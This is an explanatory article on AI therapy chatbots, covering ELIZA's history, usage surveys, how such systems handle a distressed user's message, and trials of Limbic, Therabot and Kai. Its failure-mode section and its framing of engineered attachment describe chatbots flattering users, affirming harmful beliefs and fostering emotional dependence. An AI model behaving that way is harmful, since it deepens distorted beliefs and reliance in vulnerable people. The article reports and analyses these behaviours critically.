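# AI therapy, emotional dependence and the ethics of engineered attachment

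## Background: the idea and its terms

AI therapy is the use of conversational software to treat or ease psychological distress. A person writes or talks about a problem, and the software replies in ordinary language, asks questions and suggests exercises. Such programs have existed since the 1960s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made them fluent enough that many people now discuss their problems with software before, or instead of, talking to a person.

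Two claims recur in the debate. The therapy claim is that a capable AI could be a better therapist than most people can get. For many people, the realistic alternative is a waiting list or no therapy at all, not the best clinician in the city. The dependence claim is that the qualities that would make such an AI effective could also make its users emotionally dependent on it and easy to influence.

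The arguments for and against AI therapy start from the same facts. An AI that answers at any hour can help somebody through a panic at three in the morning, but it can also become the only help that person ever tries at that hour. Software that stores years of conversation can detect that a user's low moods follow visits home, and also which appeals work on that user. Social anxiety disorder, a strong fear of other people's judgement, is a clear example of this overlap. Most people with the disorder never seek treatment, and those who do seek it wait a median of about 16 years, according to Hlynsson, Vernmark and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*. A private tool with no human on the other end suits them well. Yet contact that never involves another person can become a "safety behavior", a subtle kind of avoidance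 that keeps the fear going.

Either claim could be true without the other. A program might teach a patient to manage panic attacks in eight weeks, after which the patient no longer uses it. Or a chatbot might comfort someone every evening for years while their depression doesn't improve and evenings without it get harder. The two claims also need different evidence. An eight-week trial that tracks symptoms helps test the therapy claim, but it reveals little about what happens when a patient tries to stop.

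### ELIZA and its successors

Both claims go back to the first famous chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that held typed conversations in English by rearranging the user's own words. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, and every keyword came with templates. For example, one template matched "you", then any number of words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program cut the sentence into four parts, discarded the opening, and put the third part ("hate") into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence held several keywords, the program favoured the highest-ranked one. If it held none, the program printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

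The best-known set of rules, a script called DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the manner of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who left most of the talking to the client. Weizenbaum chose this role because patients will accept a psychiatrist who seems to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. That assumption preserves the patient's "sense of being heard and understood". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues, partly from the title of the 1966 paper, that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for research on communication between people and machines, not as a therapist or even a parody of one.

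People confided in ELIZA anyway. Berry and Ciston (2024) collect Weizenbaum's accounts of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that he was "startled" by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved. According to IEEE Spectrum, users kept their sense of intimacy even after Weizenbaum told them how the program worked. Writers now call the habit of reading understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect.

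These stories are anecdotes, and slightly polished. Berry and Ciston found several versions of the famous published dialogue, with signs that someone had tidied it for print. The stories are decent evidence that a very simple program can get people to confide in it. Nobody measured whether anyone came to depend on ELIZA or felt better for using it.

Some psychiatrists saw Weizenbaum's program as a possible treatment. He recalled many of them as "instant converts" who urged him to develop it for clinical use. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was already working on the idea. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966), published within a few weeks of Weizenbaum's paper on the program people would confide in, argued that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour (quoted by eMHIC, a digital mental health network). Colby and his colleagues expected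 human therapists to help design and run the system, not to be replaced by it.

Colby continued this work, and *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program* describes a later attempt. AI therapy descends more from self-help books and internet courses, some of which had a therapist check in by message. Then came apps such as Woebot, which delivered scripted content as a chat. People wrote the lines and rules chose among them, so a clinician could read everything the app might say before a patient did. Language models compose each reply afresh, which lets them respond to almost anything a patient brings up, but no one can check all the replies in advance.

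### Three kinds of product

A therapy chatbot, such as Therabot or Kai, is built to deliver psychological treatment. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers a continuing emotional relationship, often with a character who has a name, a face and a personality. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is meant for any task, and people use it for personal problems such as divorce as well as for work.

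These categories overlap. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, lists both Replika and Woebot as products that their makers market for mental health support. Hlynsson and colleagues interviewed Swedish patients who had used a social anxiety treatment program that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a therapy chatbot may run on the same model that people use for questions about tax.

A product's purpose affects what its makers test, what they watch for and what they count as success. A therapy chatbot has a treatment to finish, while a companion app has no natural end point. The makers of general-purpose assistants did not set out to provide care, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis in emotional distress are turning to ChatGPT for help, study finds* notes that such consumer systems have no clinical mandate and no recognised safeguards for a psychological crisis. Yet most emotional use happens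 on these assistants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed British adults about companionship and emotional support from AI, and found that 68% used general-purpose AI for it and 5% used AI designed for companionship.

### Alliance, attachment and dependence

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment that helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. A man who is sure his colleagues think he is a fool might write the thought down, list the evidence for and against it, and then test it by speaking up at the next meeting. Because the steps are explicit, CBT is well suited to software.

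Therapists of every school also care about the therapeutic alliance, which consists of the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. A patient who enjoys the sessions but thinks the exercises are pointless has a weak alliance.

Attachment is something stronger, a bond in which a person seeks closeness to a figure, draws comfort and security from it, and suffers when it is gone. Children form such bonds with parents, and adults with partners. Attachment is not unhealthy in itself, and a patient may well become attached to a good therapist.

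Emotional dependence on a chatbot means needing it for comfort or mood so much that the need persists without benefit or displaces other support. Kirk and colleagues explain how this can happen using a distinction from psychology between "liking" an experience and "wanting" it. The two usually go together, but sometimes a person keeps seeking something that gives less and less pleasure, as happens in gambling. In milder and more common cases, the activity crowds out sleep, exercise or friends.

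Patients can also rely heavily on a human therapist, and some think about the therapist all week and dread the summer break. But ordinary therapy has limits. Sessions end on the hour, the two parties have agreed what they are working on, the therapist has professional duties, and the treatment aims to leave the patient able to do without it. Reliance of this kind is a means to getting better. It becomes harmful, with a human therapist as well as a chatbot, when the patient keeps coming back with no gain or lets other relationships lapse in order to do so. Someone who writes to a chatbot for half an hour a night may be rehearsing a difficult phone call to a sister or putting it off, so hours of use are a poor measure of whether the reliance is harmful.

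Engineered attachment is attachment that developers train or design a system to produce. The term also covers a bond that nobody planned, if it follows predictably from the design and the company keeps the design because of the bond. The involvement of Weizenbaum's secretary doesn't count, since it surprised him. The same reaction would count if a company saw that it brought customers back and kept the feature for that reason.

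### How many people use AI this way, and why

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported in November 2026 that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. The headline is broader than the underlying study, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* by Dorit Hadar Shoval, Elad Refoua and colleagues, which surveyed 584 Israelis who already used AI. According to the Jerusalem Post, the researchers recruited respondents through an online panel in November 2025, and the sample does not represent all Israelis. The study counted anyone who had asked AI for such help even once. The share rose to 47% among respondents in severe distress, but that group had only 66 people.

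Other researchers have asked different groups different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) and KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, both polled American adults of all ages.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | 584 Israeli AI users aged 18–70, November 2025 | Asking AI at least once for emotional support, coping advice or mental health help | 29.3% |
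| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, census-representative | Using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Ueda | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49, commercial online panel, October 2025 | Using AI on at least one day in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns | 35% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Seeking mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
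| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |

The KFF and Pew figures are the safer guide to a whole population, and they put the American share between one adult in ten and one in six. Ueda's 35% is hard to reconcile with them, because it counts only weekly use, while Pew counted any use and still found just 20% among adults under 30 and 13% among those aged 30 to 49. Wording explains part of the gap, because Ueda's survey defined "mental health concerns" for respondents as including ordinary personal difficulties. The panel may explain more of it, since people who sign up for online surveys probably use online services more than average. The British sample matches the census, but its members had agreed to join a study of conversations with AI and may have been keener on the technology than the general public.

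Frequent use is much rarer than occasional use. In the British sample, 8% turned to AI for company or support weekly and 4% daily. Ueda classed 5.5% of respondents as heavy users, meaning daily use or long sessions on several days a week. Those with suicidal thoughts in the past year had more than twice the odds of being heavy users. Using AI for companionship is also uncommon, at 4% of American adults according to Pew Research Center.

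People turn to AI for health information mostly because it is quick. In a KFF survey of people who had used it for physical or mental health information, 65% said a major reason was wanting immediate information or support. Privacy was also a common reason, with 36% saying they felt more comfortable looking things up alone. About one in five could not afford to see a provider, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. That second share was 38% among users under 30. In a Gallup poll that PBS reported, roughly two in ten users of AI for health had been too embarrassed to talk to a person, and a similar share had previously felt ignored or dismissed by a provider.

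Those answers cover physical as well as mental health, so they are only a rough guide to why someone confides in a chatbot. In KFF's figures on mental health alone, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI for advice, against 14% of insured adults, which suggests that access to care is one reason. Hlynsson and colleagues studied only 11 Swedish patients, but these patients had used AI in actual treatment. They valued its privacy and constant availability, and said it spared them the stigma of asking for help.

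Some people use chatbots in addition to human care, while others may be using them instead. KFF found that 42% of those who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a professional. Of the 511 people in Ueda's sample who had used AI for support and had also seen a professional at some point, 28% said they had seen professionals less often since they began using AI for support. The survey did not establish whether this was because they had recovered, run out of money or found something they preferred.

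## How an AI system conducts therapy

A therapy chatbot is usually a language model plus software that steers it and checks what it writes. To see how the parts work together, suppose a student called Hannah opens one late on a Sunday and types: "Jo hasn't answered me in two days. She's obviously sick of me. I drive everyone away, I don't know why I bother."

### One message through the system

The system first has to check for signs of danger. Hannah's last few words probably mean that she is tired of making an effort with friends, but they could mean that she is thinking about suicide. Some products screen each message before the language model can reply. Limbic, which sells mental health AI to health services, describes one such product in *Our Science*. The software processes everything a patient types and can refer someone who seems at risk to a human instead of letting the model respond.

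A simpler method is to write a rule into the model's instructions. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It delivers behavioural activation, a treatment in which depressed people plan activities likely to lift their mood. Its instructions included a rule to refer users to emergency services if they disclosed suicidal thoughts. Hannah hasn't disclosed any, so a rule like that might not apply to her message. A careful system would ask her what she meant.

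The software next estimates Hannah's state. It might record a low mood, a sweeping belief based on one unanswered message, and an urge to withdraw. *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, an article from the children's mental health provider Emora Health, compares Limbic's software to a clinical supervisor that detects emotional states and clinical patterns in what a patient writes. Any such estimate is a guess. Jo may really be sick of Hannah, and a good therapist would keep that possibility open.

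The system also has to track which stage the session has reached. CBT sessions follow an order, and Limbic's version starts with setting an agenda, then moves to gathering information, identifying the problem, applying a technique and closing. Hannah has only just started, so a breathing exercise or homework task would come too soon. Kuhlmeier and colleagues made GPT-4o print a marker at each of seven phases, and gave it a goal, completion criteria and good and bad sample dialogues for each one. In early tests, the more flexible they made the conversation, the less closely the model followed the treatment. Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues instead used a second language model to track the time and the conversation and guide the first model from one phase to the next (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*).

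The language model then receives Hannah's message, the recent conversation and an instruction, perhaps to ask for evidence before suggesting another explanation, and writes a reply. Kuhlmeier and colleagues capped replies at 30 words, which leaves room for about one thought and one question. Because nobody can vet a language model's replies before it writes them, some products check each one before the user sees it. Limbic screens every reply for safety and clinical validity, and can check whether the model followed its instructions.

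A language model can use information from earlier conversations only if other software stores it and supplies it again. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* assigns this task to a component that combines the dialogue so far with relevant personal context and any outside information the model needs. A program with a good memory could remind Hannah that Jo also went silent in March, because of a broken phone. In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues describe a program that knows a patient runs with a partner on Wednesdays and finishes work early on Fridays. It could suggest inviting the partner for an extra run on Friday. They sort AI therapy systems into five levels, and memory accounts for much of the difference between them. A level 2 system can manage one session, a level 3 system can maintain continuity over weeks of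 treatment under human oversight, and a level 5 system could technically conduct therapy alone.

If Hannah replies that she has thought about killing herself, the ordinary session should stop. Software used within a health service can alert a clinician who has her records and can call her. A program with no connection to a clinic can do little more than give her a crisis number and urge her to use it.

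### Guided questioning and validation

Now suppose Hannah says she isn't suicidal, just fed up. The system could reply, "That sounds so painful. You give a lot to your friends, and you deserve people who value you." This is kind, and she may well feel better for it. But the system has accepted her reading of the silence, and by the end of the evening she is surer that Jo has dropped her.

A CBT therapist would also be kind, but would then ask questions: "Two days is a long wait when you're already worried. What do you know about Jo's week?" Hannah remembers that Jo has an exam on Monday and that Jo suggested dinner last Thursday. At the start, she was 90% sure that Jo was sick of her. When the chatbot asks again, she says 50%. It asks how she could find out more, and she decides to wish Jo luck with the exam.

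Therapists call this guided discovery. The patient does the reasoning, and the therapist picks questions that bring out evidence the patient has overlooked. Guided discovery can still include validation. Here, the opening sentence about the long wait acknowledges how Hannah feels without agreeing that Jo has had enough of her.

Early language models could already do some parts of therapy. Hodson and Williamson (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?*, tested whether models could recognise an unhelpful thought, examine its validity and reframe it. They found the suggestions reasonable, but advised against relying on the models to lead cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, a proposal for responsible development, distinguished writing an alternative belief in the style of CBT from doing the work of a therapist.

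More recent models still conduct sessions differently from people. Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), who work at the company Sword Health, studied Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra in *Move by Move*. They sorted what therapists do into ten "moves", such as inquiry, interpretation, challenge and skill building. They had the models write the therapist's next turn at each point in transcripts of human therapy, and also generated 40 sessions in which language models played both therapist and patient. A separate classifier labelled the moves, and it agreed with five psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other.

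The models asked far too many questions by human standards and neglected common CBT techniques. Baldo and colleagues classified each turn by its function, so a question that tests a rigid belief, as in the example above, counts as a challenge, while "How long have you known Jo?" counts as an inquiry. The models made too many inquiries, and tended to keep collecting details after a clinician would have started using them.

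To address this, Baldo and colleagues offered the ten moves as tools that the models had to call before replying. This roughly halved the average gap between the models' mix of moves and the clinicians', and the models matched the clinician's move 7 to 9 percentage points more often. Listing the same moves in the models' instructions had little effect. They do not claim that a more human mix is better therapy. Their figures for challenges also need some caution, because the psychologists often disagreed about which turns were challenges.

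### How clinicians grade a session

Most comparisons between chatbots and therapists rely on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which some researchers call the Cognitive Therapy Scale. *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial of CBT training for Australian social workers, describes the scale. A rater scores a session from 0 to 6 on each of 11 items, for a maximum of 66. Six items, worth 36 points, cover general therapeutic skills. The other five, worth 30 points, cover how well the therapist understands the problem and chooses and applies techniques. The Australian trial used 39 as the threshold for basic competence and Herbener and colleagues used 40, so a therapist with full marks for general skills but none on the other five items would fail under either threshold.

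Hannah's two replies would score very differently. The first would earn some credit for warmth and understanding, but almost nothing for guided discovery or focusing on key thoughts.

The scale has weaknesses even with human therapists. *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, which used a revised version, describes its reliability between raters as variable. Good judgement can also mean leaving a technique out, and raters using a version for psychosis can mark a technique as "appropriately omitted", according to the protocol *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms*. The main weakness is that the scale measures what the therapist does rather than what happens to the patient. Schuster and colleagues likewise argue that an AI system could follow a treatment closely without achieving its full benefit.

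### The Limbic trial

In March 2026 Nature Medicine published a trial in which AI outscored human therapists on this scale. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) tested the Limbic Layer, software that the company Limbic puts around a language model. The trial randomly assigned 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to a typed CBT session with one of three partners: a language model alone, the same model with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two expert clinicians scored the anonymous transcripts without knowing which partner had conducted each session.

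With the layer, the models scored 43% higher on average than without it, and all four improved by a similar amount. The models with the layer also outscored the human therapists on every aspect of competence that the clinicians rated, including empathy. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that when clinicians compared sessions on structure, rationale and avoidance of harm, they preferred the models with the layer to those without it 82.7% of the time.

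The participants saw less of a difference, and their ratings of the therapeutic alliance were statistically indistinguishable between AI and human therapists. People who had typed to software for a session felt about as well understood as those who had typed to a professional. This does not prove that the two are equal, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference, and an alliance after one session may be a poor guide to the bond a patient forms over months.

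According to Emora Health, six human therapists conducted only 26 sessions for the comparison, so one tired or slow-typing therapist could have noticeably lowered the human average. The small sample also affects Limbic's most quotable figure, that 74.3% of AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions, because that top 10% is only two or three sessions. Limbic ties this figure to "clinician wellbeing ratings" in its summary of the research but left that qualification out of its press release.

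The therapists were also at a disadvantage because they could only type. Most therapists are used to hearing a patient's voice, and many to seeing a face, but these had to work without either and write quickly while the patient waited. The software had no such disadvantage because it always works in text. The trial is good evidence that the layered models could produce typed CBT sessions that experts considered better than these therapists' sessions, but it did not compare the models with therapists working in person.

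Limbic also has a lot to gain from the result, because it sells the layer, and its own staff led the study. Random assignment and blinded raters protect against some kinds of bias, but not if the choice of therapists or the instructions given to the plain models happened to favour the product. *When AI Meets CBT*, in the therapists' newsletter Therapist Brief, reasonably called for independent replication and noted that the paper does not establish how many patients drop out, how many come to harm or who benefits.

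Limbic published a second set of figures, from people using its app in ordinary life. Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users. Some had found a wellbeing app in North America, and others were patients in the British health service's talking therapy programme who used the app alongside a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of the users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less.

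The difference of 19 percentage points does not show that the layer improved recovery, because nobody assigned users to high or low exposure. The layer does most during structured therapy and little during open conversation, so the users with high exposure were the ones who did more structured therapy. They may have been more motivated, less ill or better supported at home, any of which could help them recover with or without the app. People who start to feel better may also find it easier to keep doing the exercises, which would increase their exposure. To find out what the layer contributes, Limbic would have to give randomly chosen users a version without it and compare their recovery with that of users who have it.

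### Warmth, structure and judgement

Herbener and colleagues reported a less favorable result on the same scale in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. They invited 65 university students with mild to moderate problems, such as worry or perfectionism, to a 30-minute session with a chatbot that ran on a local computer. They excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts, and the researchers compared the scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

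The chatbot reached the competence threshold of 40 in 30 of its 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, against 40.3 for the humans, Dolan reported. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the preprint of the study, reports this gap as about 0.3 standard deviations in the humans' favour. The result depends a good deal on which humans the chatbot is compared with. It did not differ significantly from those in the six highest-quality studies, and it scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than those in five medium-quality studies. The human average was also only just above the threshold, so being "as good as a therapist" here means being barely competent.

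The chatbot did better than humans at empathy, validation and collaboration. It did worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own discoveries and adapting techniques to the individual. In Hannah's case, that would mean an understanding reply followed by a standard exercise on negative thoughts, with no question about Jo's exam. The raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, which could have biased them in either direction, and the scale they applied to text was designed for recordings.

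Other tests help to separate keeping to the structure of a session from judging what a particular patient needs, two skills that the scale adds together. *TherapyGym* (2026) scored eight language models in short simulated conversations, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the patient and Claude 3.7 as the judge. All eight were weak at setting an agenda and assigning homework, partly because five turns each left little time for either. But the chatbots with a mechanism for moving through the session did much better on structure. Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot completed all seven phases in all 48 of its sessions with simulated patients.

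Ten clinicians rated the sessions that Kuhlmeier and colleagues had generated. They praised the chatbot as structured, clear and safe, and it averaged 4.98 out of 6 for planning activities, but only 2.92 for explaining why rewarding activities help. Their main criticism was poor clinical reasoning, as the chatbot did too little to establish whether a proposed activity or reward was suitable or realistic for the person. It had these weaknesses even though the simulated users were easy patients. The clinicians rated their difficulty at 1.23 out of 6 and described them as often highly compliant.

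The results have shifted quickly. As recently as May 2025, the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) reported that human therapists outperformed ChatGPT at text-based CBT. That study asked 75 professionals and trainees to rate one transcript of each, so it isn't strong evidence about therapists or chatbots in general. The Limbic trial is newer and far larger, but its base models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are several generations old. A plain model from late 2026 might benefit less from the layer.

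### Where chatbots fail

Clinicians worry most about three failures: agreeing with harmful beliefs, missing signs of danger, and giving the same reassurance again and again.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm users too much, is hard to spot because it resembles empathy. A chatbot that tells Hannah she deserves better friends has taken her side in a dispute that may not exist. The same habit could strengthen the delusion of a patient who believes his neighbours are spying on him. Herbener told Dolan that tests of chatbots may need new methods that account for sycophancy, because challenging a client's beliefs is often part of what produces change. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in npj Digital Medicine of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but concluded that the frequency of sycophancy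 and its effect on users remain unclear.

The older evidence on detecting danger signs is poor. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models, only seven of which observed a model in live use. It pooled studies that screened for depression, anxiety, trauma or suicide risk, and estimated that GPT-4 caught 83% of true cases and wrongly flagged 23% of people without the problem. The 83% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 97%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results describe an older model more than the ones people use now.

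The best newer models do better. *K-Bench* (September 2026) tests models in high-risk mental health conversations, using simulated patients and scoring calibrated by clinicians. The leading models assessed several kinds of risk with high consistency. Weaker models repeatedly failed to explore risk, which in Hannah's case would mean offering sympathy for "I don't know why I bother" without asking what she meant. It is no longer fair to say that chatbots in general miss suicide risk, but users rarely know which model an app runs on, and a simulated patient is easier to assess than a real person who is hiding a plan.

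The third failure, repeated reassurance, matters most in obsessive-compulsive disorder and other anxiety problems. A man who fears he left the gas on asks whether the house is safe, feels relief when someone says yes, and soon has to ask again. With each answer, he learns that he cannot bear the doubt without one. Human therapists learn to stop answering and to help the patient tolerate the uncertainty. Friends get tired of the question, which unintentionally has some of the same effect, but a chatbot can keep answering indefinitely. A writer in Prospect, who had been sceptical of AI therapy, turned to ChatGPT during a panic attack and found that its warm reply helped. Over the next few weeks, the writer reached for it "again and again".

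Most of the tests above could not detect this failure because they scored conversations one at a time. Each reply to the man asking about the gas might be accurate and kind, and score well. The harm comes from giving him the same answer a ninth time. Only a system that remembers the other eight replies, and has instructions to act on them, could ask why he needs to hear it again.

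## Whether patients of AI therapy get better

Experts may rate a chatbot's session highly even when it leaves the patient as anxious as before. Researchers therefore measure patients' symptoms before and after treatment and compare the change with that in similar people who get another treatment or none. On average, people who use a therapy chatbot for a few weeks end up somewhat better off than people who get no treatment. Trials so far have not shown that AI works better than good human treatment, although in one large trial a chatbot worked better than group therapy.

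### What superiority would require

Suppose 100 depressed people use a chatbot for two months, and their average score on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27, falls from 16 to 10. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many then return to their usual state. If the average score in a similar group without the chatbot falls from 16 to 13, the chatbot accounts for three of the six points.

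Many trials compare the chatbot with a waitlist control, a group that gets no treatment until the trial ends. This shows whether the chatbot is better than waiting, but it may exaggerate the benefit, because people on the waitlist know they are getting nothing, while the others have something new to be hopeful about. It also cannot show that AI is better than a therapist, since ordinary therapy beats a waitlist too. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the AI or to a human treatment with a good record, and deliver the human treatment as a good clinic would.

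They would also need a lot of patients. Researchers usually report results as an effect size (d or g), which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. That is 25 per group for an effect of 0.8 and 400 for an effect of 0.2. Two treatments that both work probably differ by a small amount, so a trial with 30 people per group will usually find no significant difference, whether or not one exists. To show that AI is at least as good as a therapist, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse its results could be and still be acceptable, then show that any actual shortfall is smaller than that.

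Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, adds that follow-up should ideally last at least 6 to 12 months, since patients who recover can relapse months later. Chatbot trials often stop at six to eight weeks. Kabrel also proposes giving the comparison group a chatbot that makes ordinary conversation without the therapy. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would have come from having something to talk to, or from expecting to feel better.

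Expectations are hard to control because people usually know whether they are dealing with a person. Two recent trials got round this by misleading some participants. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigned 30 young adults to CBT from a chatbot and 30 to CBT from human peer counsellors, and told the second group that their counsellors were also AI. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) gave patients written feedback from an AI or a human, and told some of them the wrong source. Neither trial could show that AI is better than a therapist, because the first compared it with peer counsellors, and in the second the AI only wrote feedback to support an online course, and psychologists reviewed that feedback.

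### Therabot

The first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which a laboratory at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for four more weeks.

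Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety by 31%, and their concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These are changes within the Therabot group over eight weeks, so they include any improvement its users would have made anyway. The comparison with the waitlist is a better measure, and Therabot users improved significantly more on all three conditions at both four and eight weeks. Kabrel puts the effect on depression at eight weeks at about d = 0.8. With an effect of that size, the average user ends up less depressed than nearly 80% of the waitlist.

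Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial included no human therapists, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have inflated the effect. The 106 participants were split across three conditions, so each had only a few dozen people.

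The treatment tested in the trial also included human supervision. Staff monitored the chatbot's conversations, and Heinz and colleagues report that they intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, or about once for every four users. The same software unmonitored would be a different and riskier product. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully on its own in mental health care.

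Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average and rated their therapeutic alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. They often started conversations themselves, and activity rose in the middle of the night. Jacobson had not expected that "people would almost treat the software like a friend".

### Kai against group therapy

A larger trial in Israel, which tested a therapy chatbot called Kai, did include a human treatment. Kai runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines free conversation with exercises from CBT and several related therapies, checks in with the user every morning and evening, and remembers earlier conversations. Software scans messages for signs of acute distress, and clinicians review the ones it flags.

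The trial produced two reports. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) analysed 995 university students who had reported psychological distress. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, July 2026) gave results for 977 students, which it describes as the full number randomised, and does not account for the other 18. However, it cites the number of a registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), which puts the final enrolment at 995. The main results are also almost identical, with Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety at 2.17 points in the first report and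 2.10 in the second. Because both reports cover the same trial, the second adds detail to the first but does not replicate it.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weeks of group therapy or a waitlist. The therapy groups met weekly for 90 minutes, with a licensed clinical psychologist and about 20 students in each. Students who were already in therapy, took psychiatric medication or were acutely suicidal could not take part. Most of those who did had mild symptoms. Shoshani and colleagues give these averages before and after the 12 weeks:

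| Measure | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0–21, lower is better) | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0–27, lower is better) | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |
| Post-traumatic stress (lower is better) | 4.25 → 3.51 | 4.39 → 3.81 | 4.57 → 4.04 |
| Well-being (higher is better) | 54.86 → 61.40 | 52.39 → 53.10 | 52.95 → 50.39 |
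| Life satisfaction (higher is better) | 27.95 → 28.98 | 27.81 → 27.83 | 27.78 → 26.31 |

The groups differed most in anxiety. The Kai group's average score fell by 0.91 points, while the average rose by 1.18 in the group therapy group and by 1.16 in the waitlist group. Kai's advantage over group therapy was therefore about 2.1 points, but more than half of that came from the therapy group getting worse.

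Kai users' own improvement was small. Dividing their 0.91-point improvement on the GAD-7 by the standard deviation of 4.65 gives d = 0.20. The GAD-7 asks how often each of seven symptoms has bothered the person, and a one-point fall means that one symptom has eased by one step, for example from "more than half the days" to "several days".

Still, the waitlist is the right comparison for judging whether Kai helped, and its results suggest that these students would have become more anxious without treatment. The trial ran from April to October 2025, and Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war that June. Keeping anxiety from rising in such a period is a benefit, and Kai's 2.1-point advantage over the waitlist is a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

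The result for group therapy is harder to interpret, because students who saw a psychologist every week did no better on anxiety than those on the waitlist. The average student went to 10.3 of the 12 sessions, and checks found that the psychologists delivered over 90% of the planned content, so poor attendance or delivery doesn't explain the result. The format may explain it, since a 90-minute session shared among 20 people allows four and a half minutes each, while Kai answered students individually, at whatever hour they were anxious. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that differences in access and personalisation may explain part of the gap. Group therapy did reduce depression more than the waitlist did, and its effect did not differ significantly from Kai's after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

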